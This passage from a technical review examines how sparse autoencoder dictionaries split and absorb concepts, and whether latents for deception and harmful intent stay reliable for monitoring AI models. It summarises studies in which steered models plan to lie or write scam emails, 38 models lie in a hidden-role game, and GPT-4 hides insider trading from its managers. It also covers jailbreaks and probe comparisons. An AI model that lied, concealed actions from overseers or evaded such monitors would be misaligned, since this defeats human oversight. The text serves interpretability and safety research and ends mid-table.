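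Splitting can stop early when the data are simple. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on points that formed a cross in a plane, and only four latents ever fired, one for each arm. Language-model activations are much more complex. Ten independent features of fixed strength have 1,023 combinations in which at least one is present, each on its own ray from the origin. If the strengths vary, the number of rays is unlimited. A dictionary with a latent for every ray would be close to a list of the training inputs.

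This result counts against Bricken and colleagues' conjecture that a dictionary of unlimited size would return the network's true features, at least for SAEs with this objective. But it only shows what the objective favors in the limit, and real dictionaries have far fewer latents than training inputs. A dictionary of practical size may still contain many latents that match real features.

### Curved concepts

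Features for some concepts can keep splitting because the concepts vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that the language model Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days, years, temperatures and colours lie on smooth, curved shapes called manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, so the positions between the named days affect the output.

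An SAE can describe such a shape with a small, fixed group of latents whose activations act as coordinates, or it can tile the shape by giving each region its own latents. Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs and found that many partly redundant latents covered each shape, with neither arrangement appearing in pure form. Adding more of these latents kept improving the reconstruction even when they far outnumbered the dimensions the shape occupied.

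In most of the SAEs, for example, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit and others carried information about the decade. As with the colours and shapes, a dictionary could cover a century with twenty such latents or with a hundred single-year ones, and we can't infer from either number how many concepts the network has.

Bhalla and colleagues took three latents for each of three known shapes and compared ways of grouping them by shape. Decoder similarity was unreliable, while statistics on which latents fire together or exclude one another worked much better. Measures of splitting that rely on decoder similarity may therefore miss some of the latents that divide a curved concept.

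In Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the question is how curved concepts affect a growing dictionary. Their model treats training as the problem of dividing $N$ latents among features. Feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and adds a loss of $L_i(n_i)$ when it has $n_i$ latents, so the best division minimises

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

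For a feature that is simply present or absent, the first latent lowers the training loss and a second doesn't lower it further. If all features were like this, a growing dictionary would add them in order of frequency, much as Templeton and colleagues observed on Claude 3 Sonnet. For a curved feature, additional latents can keep lowering the loss, which leaves fewer latents for rare features.

Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a feature with $n$ latents falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the total number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, a dictionary 100 times larger would cover only about 29 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most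 common feature was curved, a dictionary of 100 million latents covered just 3 million features, because most of the latents went to the curved one.

They do not know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on points around a circle, adding latents kept lowering the loss even after there were dozens. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the improvement stopped early. Dorrell's idealised dictionary would keep splitting in that case too, since the points still lie on an unlimited number of rays. The encoder probably explains the difference. A latent needs a threshold to fire only on a short arc. If the points vary in distance, the same threshold lets distant points activate the latent over a wide arc and stops nearby points from activating it at all. A real encoder may thus prevent some of the splitting that the objective alone would reward.

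### Do different training runs find the same latents?

If SAEs find the network's true features, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find largely the same latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose compared such runs on a layer of Llama 3 8B, using dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, and found that only 30% of the latents were shared. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

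However, the design of the SAE matters. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with each other more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. This may partly explain why Leask and colleagues found counterparts for 94% of latents when they compared small GPT-2 dictionaries of equal size.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the starting weights. For each latent in one run, they counted how many other runs contained a match, meaning a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the original. They call a latent stable if it has a match in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it has one in at most 5%. The table compares this design with two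 others.

| SAE design | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

About 8% of the latents in TopK SAEs were still unstable after training on ten times as many tokens. These latents fire less often than stable ones and mostly respond to surface features such as fragments of words. Removing them also did little harm. Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones fire, but this still damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than masking the stable ones.

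Unstable latents differ individually between runs, but together they span much the same region of the activation space each time, so they are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs, although the SAEs still recovered the plane approximately. Bhalla and colleagues similarly argue that different runs can tile the shape of a curved concept in different but equally valid ways. In such cases the network determines the region, but the positions of the boundaries inside it depend partly on chance.

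Every run minimises the same loss, so agreement between runs rules out chance but not the influence of the objective. If the objective favours exclusive categories, they should appear in each run. L1 SAEs are the most stable of the three designs, and Dorrell's conditions also apply most directly to them.

A better control keeps the objective and changes the network. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, and the share of reproducible latents fell sharply. Most reproducible latents therefore depend on something the network has learned. But the experiment used only one dictionary size, so it does not show whether a broad latent splits into the same narrower latents in every run.

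The same experiment also weakens the argument that the finer latents are true features because they are easy to interpret. SAEs trained on the random network could still receive high interpretability scores. Bricken and colleagues have stronger evidence in their latents for "the", which predict different words in different branches of mathematics. But combined latents would do this too, because a latent that adds both a "the" direction and a topology direction should make topology words more likely, whether or not the network has a separate feature for "the" in topology.

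### What can one infer from a split?

A split does support the conclusion that the network's activations differ between the cases the old latent grouped together. If all those activations lay on a single ray, a second latent could not lower the loss. For example, the base64 latents suggest that the activations of Bricken and colleagues' model differ between digits and letters. Training a second time can show whether such a difference was an accident of the first run.

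A concept can split into finer latents even if the network does not treat the finer cases as separate concepts. Zhang and colleagues note that a sparsity constraint should produce nearly disjoint latents, since overlapping latents would fire together and make the description less sparse. The number of latents that share a concept also depends on the dictionary's size and on how common the concept is. The boundaries between the finer latents are more informative about the network, especially if they recur under a different training objective. If they do, researchers can test whether moving an activation across a boundary affects later layers in a way that moving it within one side does not.

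A split also doesn't show that the network has lost the general concept. When latents for breeds replace the dog latent, the network may still have a dog feature and use it exactly as before. An overseer with a rule about dogs should therefore use labelled examples to check that the breed latents together cover the cases the dog latent covered.

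## Can a dictionary keep the general concept alongside the finer ones?

In an ordinary SAE, the sparsity penalty discourages a general latent from being active alongside a specific one. The general latent might survive if it could reduce the loss in a way that the specific one could not. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss that makes this possible.

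### Nested dictionaries

A Matryoshka SAE contains several dictionaries, each inside the next. Bussmann and colleagues trained one with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B. The smallest dictionary contains the first 2,048 latents, the next three contain the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and the largest contains all 65,536.

The encoder computes every latent's activation once, and a BatchTopK rule keeps the strongest. The decoder then produces five reconstructions, each from the latents of one dictionary only. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes, the loss is

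$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}, \qquad \hat{x}_m = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m} z_i d_i$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is an extra term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent. The first 2,048 latents have to rebuild the activation without any help, so training favours directions that are useful on many inputs. The last 34,816 latents contribute only to the largest reconstruction and can specialise.

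The toy model with a parent feature on 25% of inputs and a child on 5% shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the small dictionary contains only the parent's latent and the large one contains both latents. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, nothing in the small dictionary fires on the child's inputs, so the squared error there is 2 instead of 1, and the average error rises by 0.05. With an L1 penalty on both dictionaries, absorption reduces the penalty by $0.05\lambda$ in the small one and $0.029\lambda$ in the large one. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the total reduction is about 0.008, which is less than the rise in error, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss. It would do so only if $\lambda$ were above 0.63.

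Bussmann and colleagues saw the difference in a small language model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. With 1,000 latents, the general latent stopped firing on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for Lily and Sue, as well as a general one that still fired on both names.

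### Gains and costs

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with six other designs on Gemma 2 2B, training them all on the same data in the same order. BatchTopK is the closest baseline, differing only in that it has a single reconstruction. The table shows the results at an average of 40 active latents per token.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
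| Latents needed per letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Another test measured how well a single latent could classify texts in 35 tasks about professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. Matryoshka SAEs did better than BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level, and better than all the other designs when few latents were active.

Two further tests concern concept erasure. In one, the researchers trained a classifier on biased data, such as data in which all the nurses are women, and then ablated the latents for gender. If these latents isolate gender, the classifier should become better at recognising professions. In the other, they ablated the latents for one class and checked whether only the classifier for that class got worse. Matryoshka SAEs clearly outperformed all six baselines on both tests. However, both measure effects on classifiers, not on what the language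 model writes.

The nested loss lengthened training by about half. Reconstruction was slightly worse, but this mattered less than it appears from the table, because the language model predicted text about as well from Matryoshka reconstructions as from standard ones when many latents were active. On a chess model, Matryoshka SAEs had no clear advantage and did slightly worse with many active latents.

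The protection works only when the general latent belongs to a smaller dictionary than the specific one. If both are among the last 34,816 latents, every reconstruction that includes one also includes the other, and absorption still lowers the training loss. Features that occur often are the most likely to end up in the small dictionaries. A general but rare concept, as deception may be, could therefore end up among the last latents and lose cases to absorption.

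### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* shows that an SAE with too few latents for two correlated features mixes part of one into the latent for the other. The smallest dictionary inside a Matryoshka SAE has this problem because it has so few latents.

If the toy model has only one latent, pointing it exactly along the parent's direction $w_0$ gives an average squared error of 0.05, because the reconstruction omits the child's direction $w_1$ on the 5% of inputs that contain it. Tilting the latent towards $w_0 + 0.236\,w_1$ lowers the error to 0.038. Training gave a similar result in the paper's experiment, where the child's component of the latent was about a quarter of the parent's.

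Under hedging, the tilted latent fires at 0.97 when the parent feature occurs alone and at 1.20 when the child is present. A rule with a threshold of 1 would therefore miss every case where the parent occurs alone. Absorption has the opposite effect, making the general latent fire too weakly on the child's cases.

A stronger L1 penalty does not help here, because the tilt doesn't make the latent fire on more inputs. Hedging also happens without a hierarchy. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative amount of the other. The toy SAE recovered both features correctly when it had a latent for each.

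To look for hedging on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and kept training them alongside unmodified copies. They then measured how far the old decoder directions had moved along the new ones, compared with random directions. Hedging was much stronger in dictionaries of 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536.

In one case, a single latent added to the dictionary came to fire on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most responds to "rel", an HTML attribute used in these links and elsewhere, and it lost part of the stylesheet direction. On the hedging account, that part did not belong to the broader concept, so growing a dictionary can repair an old latent as well as damage it.

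Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption at the price of more hedging, since their inner dictionaries are small. *Feature Hedging* tries to balance the two errors by giving each dictionary's loss a weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m\left(\|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \lambda S_m\right) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $S_m$ is the sparsity penalty on the first $m$ latents. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner dictionary made the errors almost cancel. When the children occurred on 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight suited all three. With the best compromise weight, the parent's latent still included some of the most common child and lost some of its activation on the rarest. If kinds of harm behaved the same way, a general harm latent would respond too strongly to common kinds and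 too weakly to rare ones.

The same weighting helped on Gemma 2 2B. When each dictionary had 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, the SAE did better than an ordinary SAE and a standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, splitting and one of the erasure tests, and absorption stayed low. On the test with biased classifiers, higher weights on the small dictionaries worked better, and the researchers could not fully explain the discrepancy.

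### A tree inside the dictionary

A Matryoshka SAE doesn't record which general latent a specific one belongs to. The design that Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, introduce does so by arranging the latents in layers. Each latent has one parent in an earlier layer or hangs directly from an imaginary root. A child can fire only when its parent does:

$$z_c^* = \begin{cases} z_c & \text{if } z_p^* > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

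A child therefore cannot activate in place of its own parent, although a latent elsewhere in the tree still could. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the first layer must reconstruct the activation alone, the first two layers must reconstruct it together, and so on.

A fixed tree would leave many children attached to parents that hardly ever fire. During training, the algorithm therefore takes latents that haven't fired for more than 10 million tokens and moves them to parents whose total loss is large relative to the number of children they already have. In one test with four layers, this brought the share of dead latents close to zero. Without it, 8% of the latents in one layer stayed dead. Cao and colleagues still list dead latents among the design's main weaknesses.

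In a test on GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 24,600 latents absorbed and split concepts much less than TopK SAEs and about as little as Matryoshka SAEs, and they reconstructed the activations better than both. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select latents with an iterative algorithm, had the best reconstruction but more absorption than TopK SAEs. Reconstruction accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether the general concepts have survived.

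### Is the hierarchy the network's own?

In a tree, a child latent can fire only when its parent does, whether or not their meanings are related. Cao and colleagues show that this pattern can be misleading. In one Tree SAE, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was weakly active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" fired. The usual test, which checks only which latents fire together, would therefore count the political party latent as a child of the time latent. Another latent had no apparent meaning but fired on 20% of tokens, and many other latents qualified as its children.

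They therefore add a second condition. They train a probe to detect the tokens on which the child latent fires, and compare the probe's direction $d^*$ with the decoder directions of the child and the parent:

$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p)$$

The score is high only if both latents help rebuild the child concept. The political latent fails, but two latents for more specific time expressions pass. To compare designs, Cao and colleagues counted the pairs in which both latents' directions were among the five in the whole dictionary closest to the probe's direction. Tree SAEs had far more such pairs than the other designs, although some pairs in their trees failed.

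The Tree SAE's loss pushes parent and child directions towards meeting the condition, so this result is not fully independent evidence of a hierarchy in the network. It shows that the training works as intended, but a network without such a hierarchy might also yield pairs that meet the condition.

There are other reasons to doubt that these trees copy the network's structure. When Bussmann and colleagues traced latents across ordinary SAEs of increasing size, some had several parents, and they kept only the closest one to make the diagrams readable. A Tree SAE also has to keep one parent per latent, so "blue square" would lose either "blue" or "square" as a parent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that a Matryoshka loss does not guarantee the same useful latents in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

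Dorrell's argument implies that a network with a hierarchy and one with exclusive categories can produce identical activations, so telling them apart requires evidence from the network's later computations. In the spelling experiment on Gemma 2 2B, for example, the part of the "short" latent that affected the answer was the "starts with S" direction. A dictionary whose general latent fires on "short" therefore matches something the network uses. No comparable test supports the trees for more abstract concepts.

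### Remedies without a hierarchy

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, trace absorption to the fact that ordinary sparsity penalties treat each input separately. They add a penalty that depends on a latent's activations over a whole batch of inputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2\left(\|Z_i\|_2 + \|Z_{j(i)}\|_2\right)$$

$Z_i$ lists the activations of latent $i$ over the batch, $j(i)$ is the other latent whose decoder direction is most similar to that of latent $i$, and $\rho_i$ is the cosine similarity between the two directions, or zero if that is negative.

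In a batch of 1,000 inputs from the toy model, the parent occurs on 250 and the child on 50 of those. Going from separate latents to full absorption lowers the total L1 from 300 to 271, so an L1 penalty favors absorption. The same change raises the new penalty, because the sum of the two norms increases from $\sqrt{250} + \sqrt{50} \approx 22.9$ to $\sqrt{200} + \sqrt{100} \approx 24.1$. The factor $\rho_i^2$ also rises from 0 to 0.5, since the absorbing latent now shares the parent's direction.

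The norms alone do not rule out slight absorption. In this example, their sum is lowest when the child's latent absorbs one third of the parent's activation. Jin and colleagues' guarantee applies only when absorption exceeds such a minimum, as it did in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

On Gemma 2 2B, adding this penalty to a BatchTopK SAE with 65,536 latents reduced absorption and splitting without harming reconstruction. It also did better than OrtSAE, which pushes decoder directions apart. Matryoshka SAEs had even less absorption and splitting but poorer reconstruction.

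The penalty applies to similar latents whether or not they ever fire together. In the geometric model of the weekdays, the directions for neighbouring days had a similarity of 0.86, so the penalty would penalize the Monday and Tuesday latents even though they represent different days. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress distinct features with similar directions.

Dalili and Mahdavi instead give each unit of the dictionary a small subspace rather than a single direction, in a design they call the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA). Only a few units can be active at once, and a penalty keeps the number of dimensions in each unit low. They prove that if a unit has at least as many dimensions as a feature, the best solution under their objective puts the whole feature into one unit. They also trained SASA and five standard SAE designs on artificial data containing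 shapes, including a circle. The standard designs spread each shape over tens to hundreds of latents, while SASA used one unit for each.

Dalili and Mahdavi report less splitting and absorption than in standard SAEs on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, using roughly half the training tokens. In a dictionary like theirs, "weekday" could remain one unit, with Monday as a position inside it. A rule about weekdays would then refer to the whole unit, and a more specific rule could refer to part of it.

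### Losing the old concept is not inevitable

Bussmann and colleagues' comparison is close to a controlled experiment on refinement, because only the loss changes while the network, the number of latents, the sparsity and the training data stay the same. The general letter latents lose many of their cases under one loss and few under the other. Absorption rose again when the researchers gave the larger dictionaries more weight, and also when they reduced the five nested dictionaries to three. Adding finer concepts therefore doesn't have to damage the general one, and the amount of damage depends on the training loss.

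An overseer who plans to enlarge a dictionary can help keep a rule valid by choosing a loss that protects general latents, and should check that the latent the rule relies on is among those protected. The protection is only approximate, because some absorption remains and hedging can change how strongly the latent responds to different cases.

General latents survive in a Matryoshka SAE because training requires them to reconstruct the activation without the finer ones. But an agent that learns finer concepts may have no similar reason to keep a working version of the general one, unless something it does still depends on the general concept alone.

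## Do features for deception and harm still detect their targets in larger dictionaries?

Most of the evidence on splitting and absorption comes from concepts that are easy to label, such as letters and place names. An overseer is more likely to write rules about deception or harm. Researchers have labeled some latents as representing deception or harm, but such a latent is useful for monitoring only if it fires when a model actually deceives someone or a user asks for something harmful.

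### Safety-relevant latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues searched their Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries for latents related to ways an AI system might cause harm. In the dictionary of about 1 million latents, they found latents for secrecy, sycophantic praise and security vulnerabilities in code. The dictionary of about 34 million has latents for manipulation, hiding one's strength, scam emails, biological weapons and treacherous turns, in which someone cooperates until they can gain by betraying the others. A general harm latent fires on texts about drugs, credit card theft, violence and abuse. The researchers estimated that it contributed more than any other latent to the word "cannot" when Claude refused to explain how to make methamphetamine.

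Some of these latents also change what Claude does. When the researchers held the secrecy latent at five times its highest observed value, Claude planned in its scratchpad to lie to the user. With the scam latent at ten times its maximum, it wrote a scam email it would normally refuse.

But Templeton and colleagues warn that they have shown only that these latents are plausibly useful for safety, not that they are useful in practice. They note that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. In their printed examples, the latents respond to other people's conduct. The treacherous-turn latent fires on passages about a buyer who changes course once a takeover is complete and a prosecutor who goes back on a deal. The latent for hiding one's strength fires on characters who wait years for revenge.

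In one case, the researchers looked at an untruthful answer from Claude. They asked it to forget a word, which a model of this kind cannot do, and Claude claimed to have forgotten it. A latent for internal conflicts and dilemmas was active just before that answer. When the researchers held this latent at twice its maximum activation, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. Latents with similar directions concern trade-offs, legal conflicts, reluctance and guilt. Someone searching the labels for "deception" would probably have missed this latent.

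Templeton and colleagues report little about how many cases these latents miss. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activations for each of four simpler latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strong activations matched the labels well. This measures specificity, or how reliably the concept is present when the latent fires. Absorption lowers recall, which they call sensitivity and found harder to measure.

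### Lying in a social deduction game

To count missed lies, researchers need a clear set of lies. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, obtained one by adapting the party game Secret Hitler. Each model read an invented transcript of a game in which it was the secret leader of the Fascist team. In the sixth round, two other players demanded that it say whether it was Liberal or Fascist, so it was lying if it claimed to be Liberal. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them, and the prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win.

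All 38 models in the main test lied at least once, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. So did all six models in a variant with teams of snails and slugs. These results don't show how often models lie, because each model played only 2 to 30 times and a single lie was enough to count. They also don't show that models lie without encouragement, as the paper acknowledges.

The researchers then looked for deception latents in a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 latents. Four latents had automatic labels that seemed relevant: "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive in most of the lies. Only latent 5665, with a label about secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. The four latents were also mostly inactive on transcripts from an earlier study in which GPT-4 had concealed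 insider trading from its managers. An appendix makes the result less clear because it lists two of the four among latents that are "consistently flagged", though this may only mean that keyword searches kept finding them.

Latent 5665 may respond to the game rather than to lying. Every game transcript involves hidden roles, and DeLeeuw and colleagues do not report whether the latent is inactive when a player with a hidden role tells the truth. The insider trading transcripts raise a different problem, because Gemma was only reading a lie that another model had told.

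DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop the lies by steering Llama 3.3 70B in the snail game. They adjusted more than 100 latents related to deception, identity and secrecy on a scale from −1, which suppresses a latent completely, to +1. The model still claimed to be a snail when they set the latent for "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme. By contrast, suppressing latents for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas.

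There were a few exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes stopped the model from lying but badly damaged its coherence. Amplifying a latent for "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie when it otherwise would not have.

The failed suppression may add little to the detection result, because suppressing a deception latent that is already at zero during a lie changes nothing. A latent that is inactive for any reason would fail both tests, so the two failures are not independent evidence that the network handles deception in some unusual way.

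The researchers also ran an experiment that ignored the labels. They gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and compared the SAE activations for prompts where it made the trade with those where it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters. However, the latents that differed most concerned securities regulation, financial transactions, code for executing trades and quantity fields in data. These describe the subject matter, so differences in the prompts' wording might have produced the clusters. The groups also differed in whether Llama made an illegal trade, which is a separate question from whether it lied about one.

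DeLeeuw and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They did not compare dictionaries of different sizes on the same model, so their results don't show whether deception latents become less reliable as a dictionary grows.

### Why might a deception latent stay at zero?

A latent with the label "deception" may fail to fire on a lie for at least four reasons.

A latent's label may be wrong, because the texts it was based on can suggest a pattern that does not hold elsewhere. Researchers can check the label by collecting new texts, some that fit it and some that do not. If the latent does not fire on most of the texts that fit, or fires just as often on the others, the label is wrong.

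The latent may track text about deception rather than the act of deceiving. If so, it would fire on a news report about fraud but not on the sentence "I am a Snail". Labels such as "misinformation in news contexts" suggest that this explains at least some of the inactive latents in the game.

The game can test whether a latent responds to lying. "I am a Snail" is true if the prompt puts the model on the Snail team and a lie if the prompt makes it the leader of the Slugs, so the latent should fire only in the second case. Researchers should also swap the team names in half of the games, so that a latent cannot pass by responding to the word "Slug". Latent 5665 would fail this test if it responded to hidden roles in general.

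The game's rules mention deception several times, so a latent for the topic should fire on those passages. DeLeeuw and colleagues do not make clear whether they counted activations there or only on the model's answer.

Absorption would make a deception latent detect some kinds of lie but miss others. Suppose a latent for bluffing in games has absorbed the general direction for lying. The deception latent might then fire on lies in business emails but not on lies in the game. Researchers could check this by repeating the ablation test that Chanin and colleagues used on the word "short", with a probe for lying instead of the one for first letters.

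The concept may also be missing from the dictionary. In that case, a probe could detect lies from the network's activations but would do worse on the SAE's reconstructions. If the probe did equally well on both, the information would be in the dictionary, perhaps spread over latents with other labels. The concept of an AI assistant lying could plausibly be missing, because the training data for the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries contained no conversations in the assistant's format, and rare concepts often get no latent of their own.

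These explanations also differ in what a larger dictionary would do. It should help if the concept is missing, but may make detection worse if the cause is absorption. If the latent only tracks text about deception, a larger dictionary might split it into latents for fraud, betrayal and propaganda without producing one that detects lies.

All four depend on the network representing lying in a form that a probe can detect. If a probe can't detect lying even from the original activations, a larger dictionary is unlikely to help.

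### Latents and probes for harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind carried out part of this comparison for harmful requests. They tested whether SAE latents could detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. They used about 4,000 requests for training, some of which contained jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

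They then tested the classifiers on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of these requests looked harmful but were not, such as an instruction to repeat a harmful request in capital letters.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new requests. AUROC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful request a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A single direction in Gemma's activations is therefore enough to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly.

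No single latent could separate even the training requests. A classifier with about 20 latents could, and it also worked on other requests of the same kind, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new requests. An overseer who replaces one broad latent with a list of finer ones could have the same problem, because the list may cover every known kind of harmful request and still miss a new one. The experiment did not compare dictionary sizes, so it does not show that splitting caused the gap.

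The SAE's reconstructions also lost some of the information. On the new requests, a probe trained on the reconstructions had an AUROC 0.048 lower than one trained on the activations, which means that the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about one in a thousand to one in twenty. On held-out requests of the familiar kind, AUROC was only about 0.002 lower. Most of the information therefore survived reconstruction, although no single latent held it.

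Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap between the latents and the linear probe. This suggests that both the choice of training text and dictionary size matter for safety concepts.

Smith and colleagues give several possible explanations for the remaining gap. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or not at all. The latents may also represent accidental patterns in the data just as well as they represent harm. In an early version of the experiment, one of the best latents for telling the harmful and harmless sets apart responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers then cleaned the data, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

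The interpretability researcher Sam Marks disputes that such an experiment tests SAEs. He argues that even a perfect dictionary might not give better results on new data, because the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor.

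Another commenter in the discussion that Marks joined suggested that the model may have its own concept of harm, similar but not identical to the one in the test data. A latent could track the model's concept perfectly and still score lower than a probe trained on human labels. The commenter proposed testing how well latents predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. The difference between the two concepts matters for a model of ontology refinement, because the overseer's rule uses the human concept while the agent's behaviour depends on its own. For blocking harmful requests, however, the human labels are the relevant standard, and the probe did better on them.

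Other comparisons mostly agree. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that latents sometimes beat ordinary methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to how well a dictionary performs on practical tasks. Larger dictionaries usually have lower reconstruction error, but they may not be better at detecting harm.

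Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found linear probes better than SAE latents at detecting deceptive behaviour. They mention one partial exception, in which Anthropic researchers found latents slightly better at detecting misuse of biology. The classifier in that study used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helped it find information spread over many tokens. These studies ran in parallel on different tasks, so they are not replications of the DeepMind experiment.

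### Is deception spread over thousands of latents?

If no single latent detects deception, the information may be spread over many. *Disentangling Deception and Hallucination Failures in LLMs* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports between 1,000 and 10,000 latents "associated with behavior regulation". It defines deception as an answer that fails to express something the model knows, and hallucination as an answer given without the necessary knowledge.

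They collected questions about cities, films, players and songs that a model could answer correctly, then trained it to give wrong answers to some and evasive answers to others. To confirm that it retained the facts, they used jailbreaks, which recovered the correct answer in about three quarters of cases.

The number of latents is weak evidence about how an ordinary SAE would represent deception. Lu and colleagues trained their SAE on activations they had first compressed with a network that they had also trained to tell correct, evasive, wrong and hallucinated answers apart. Their latents therefore reflect a representation that already favours these distinctions. The number also depends on the dictionary's size and on how strong an association has to be to count.

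Lu and colleagues found that the four kinds of question share only some of the latents, so deception about films may activate different latents from deception about cities. If an ordinary dictionary divided deception by subject in this way, an overseer would need examples from every subject to find all the relevant latents.

Their classifier also mistook 44.5% of correct answers for deceptive ones, though it rarely confused correct answers with hallucinations. The compressed activations seemed to show more clearly whether the model knew the answer than whether it was expressing it. A deception latent might therefore be unreliable because the network only weakly represents the difference between honest and deceptive answers. But this model had learned to give wrong answers to particular questions, which may involve little resembling a decision to deceive.

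### Choosing a dictionary for safety concepts

Because safety concepts are rare in ordinary text, a dictionary that works well in general may have few latents for them. Labelling every latent in many dictionaries to find the best one would be expensive. In *Safe-SAIL*, Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) propose a way to compare dictionaries before labelling them.

They collect queries about pornography, politics, violence and terrorism. For each query, a language model writes a second version that leaves out the sensitive concept and otherwise changes as little as possible. The score of latent $k$ is the share of pairs in which it fires on the original but not on the rewritten version:

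$$\text{freq}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Q^{C}_{k,i}\left(1 - Q^{D}_{k,i}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs. $Q^{C}_{k,i}$ is 1 if the latent fires on the original query in pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $Q^{D}_{k,i}$ is the same for the rewritten version. If a latent fires on 40 of 100 violent queries and on the rewritten versions of 10 of those 40, its score is 0.30. A latent that responds only to the style or format of the queries fires on both versions and scores close to zero.

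Weng and colleagues compare dictionaries by the number of latents that score above 0.25 and by the average score. They used TopK SAEs trained on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, all with 20,480 latents but with different numbers of them active. The table shows the results for SAEs trained on the output of one layer's MLP, the part of the layer that contains its neurons. The last column shows how well a language model could predict a latent's activity from its written explanation.

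| Active latents | Latents scoring above 0.25 | Safety latents found | Quality of explanations |
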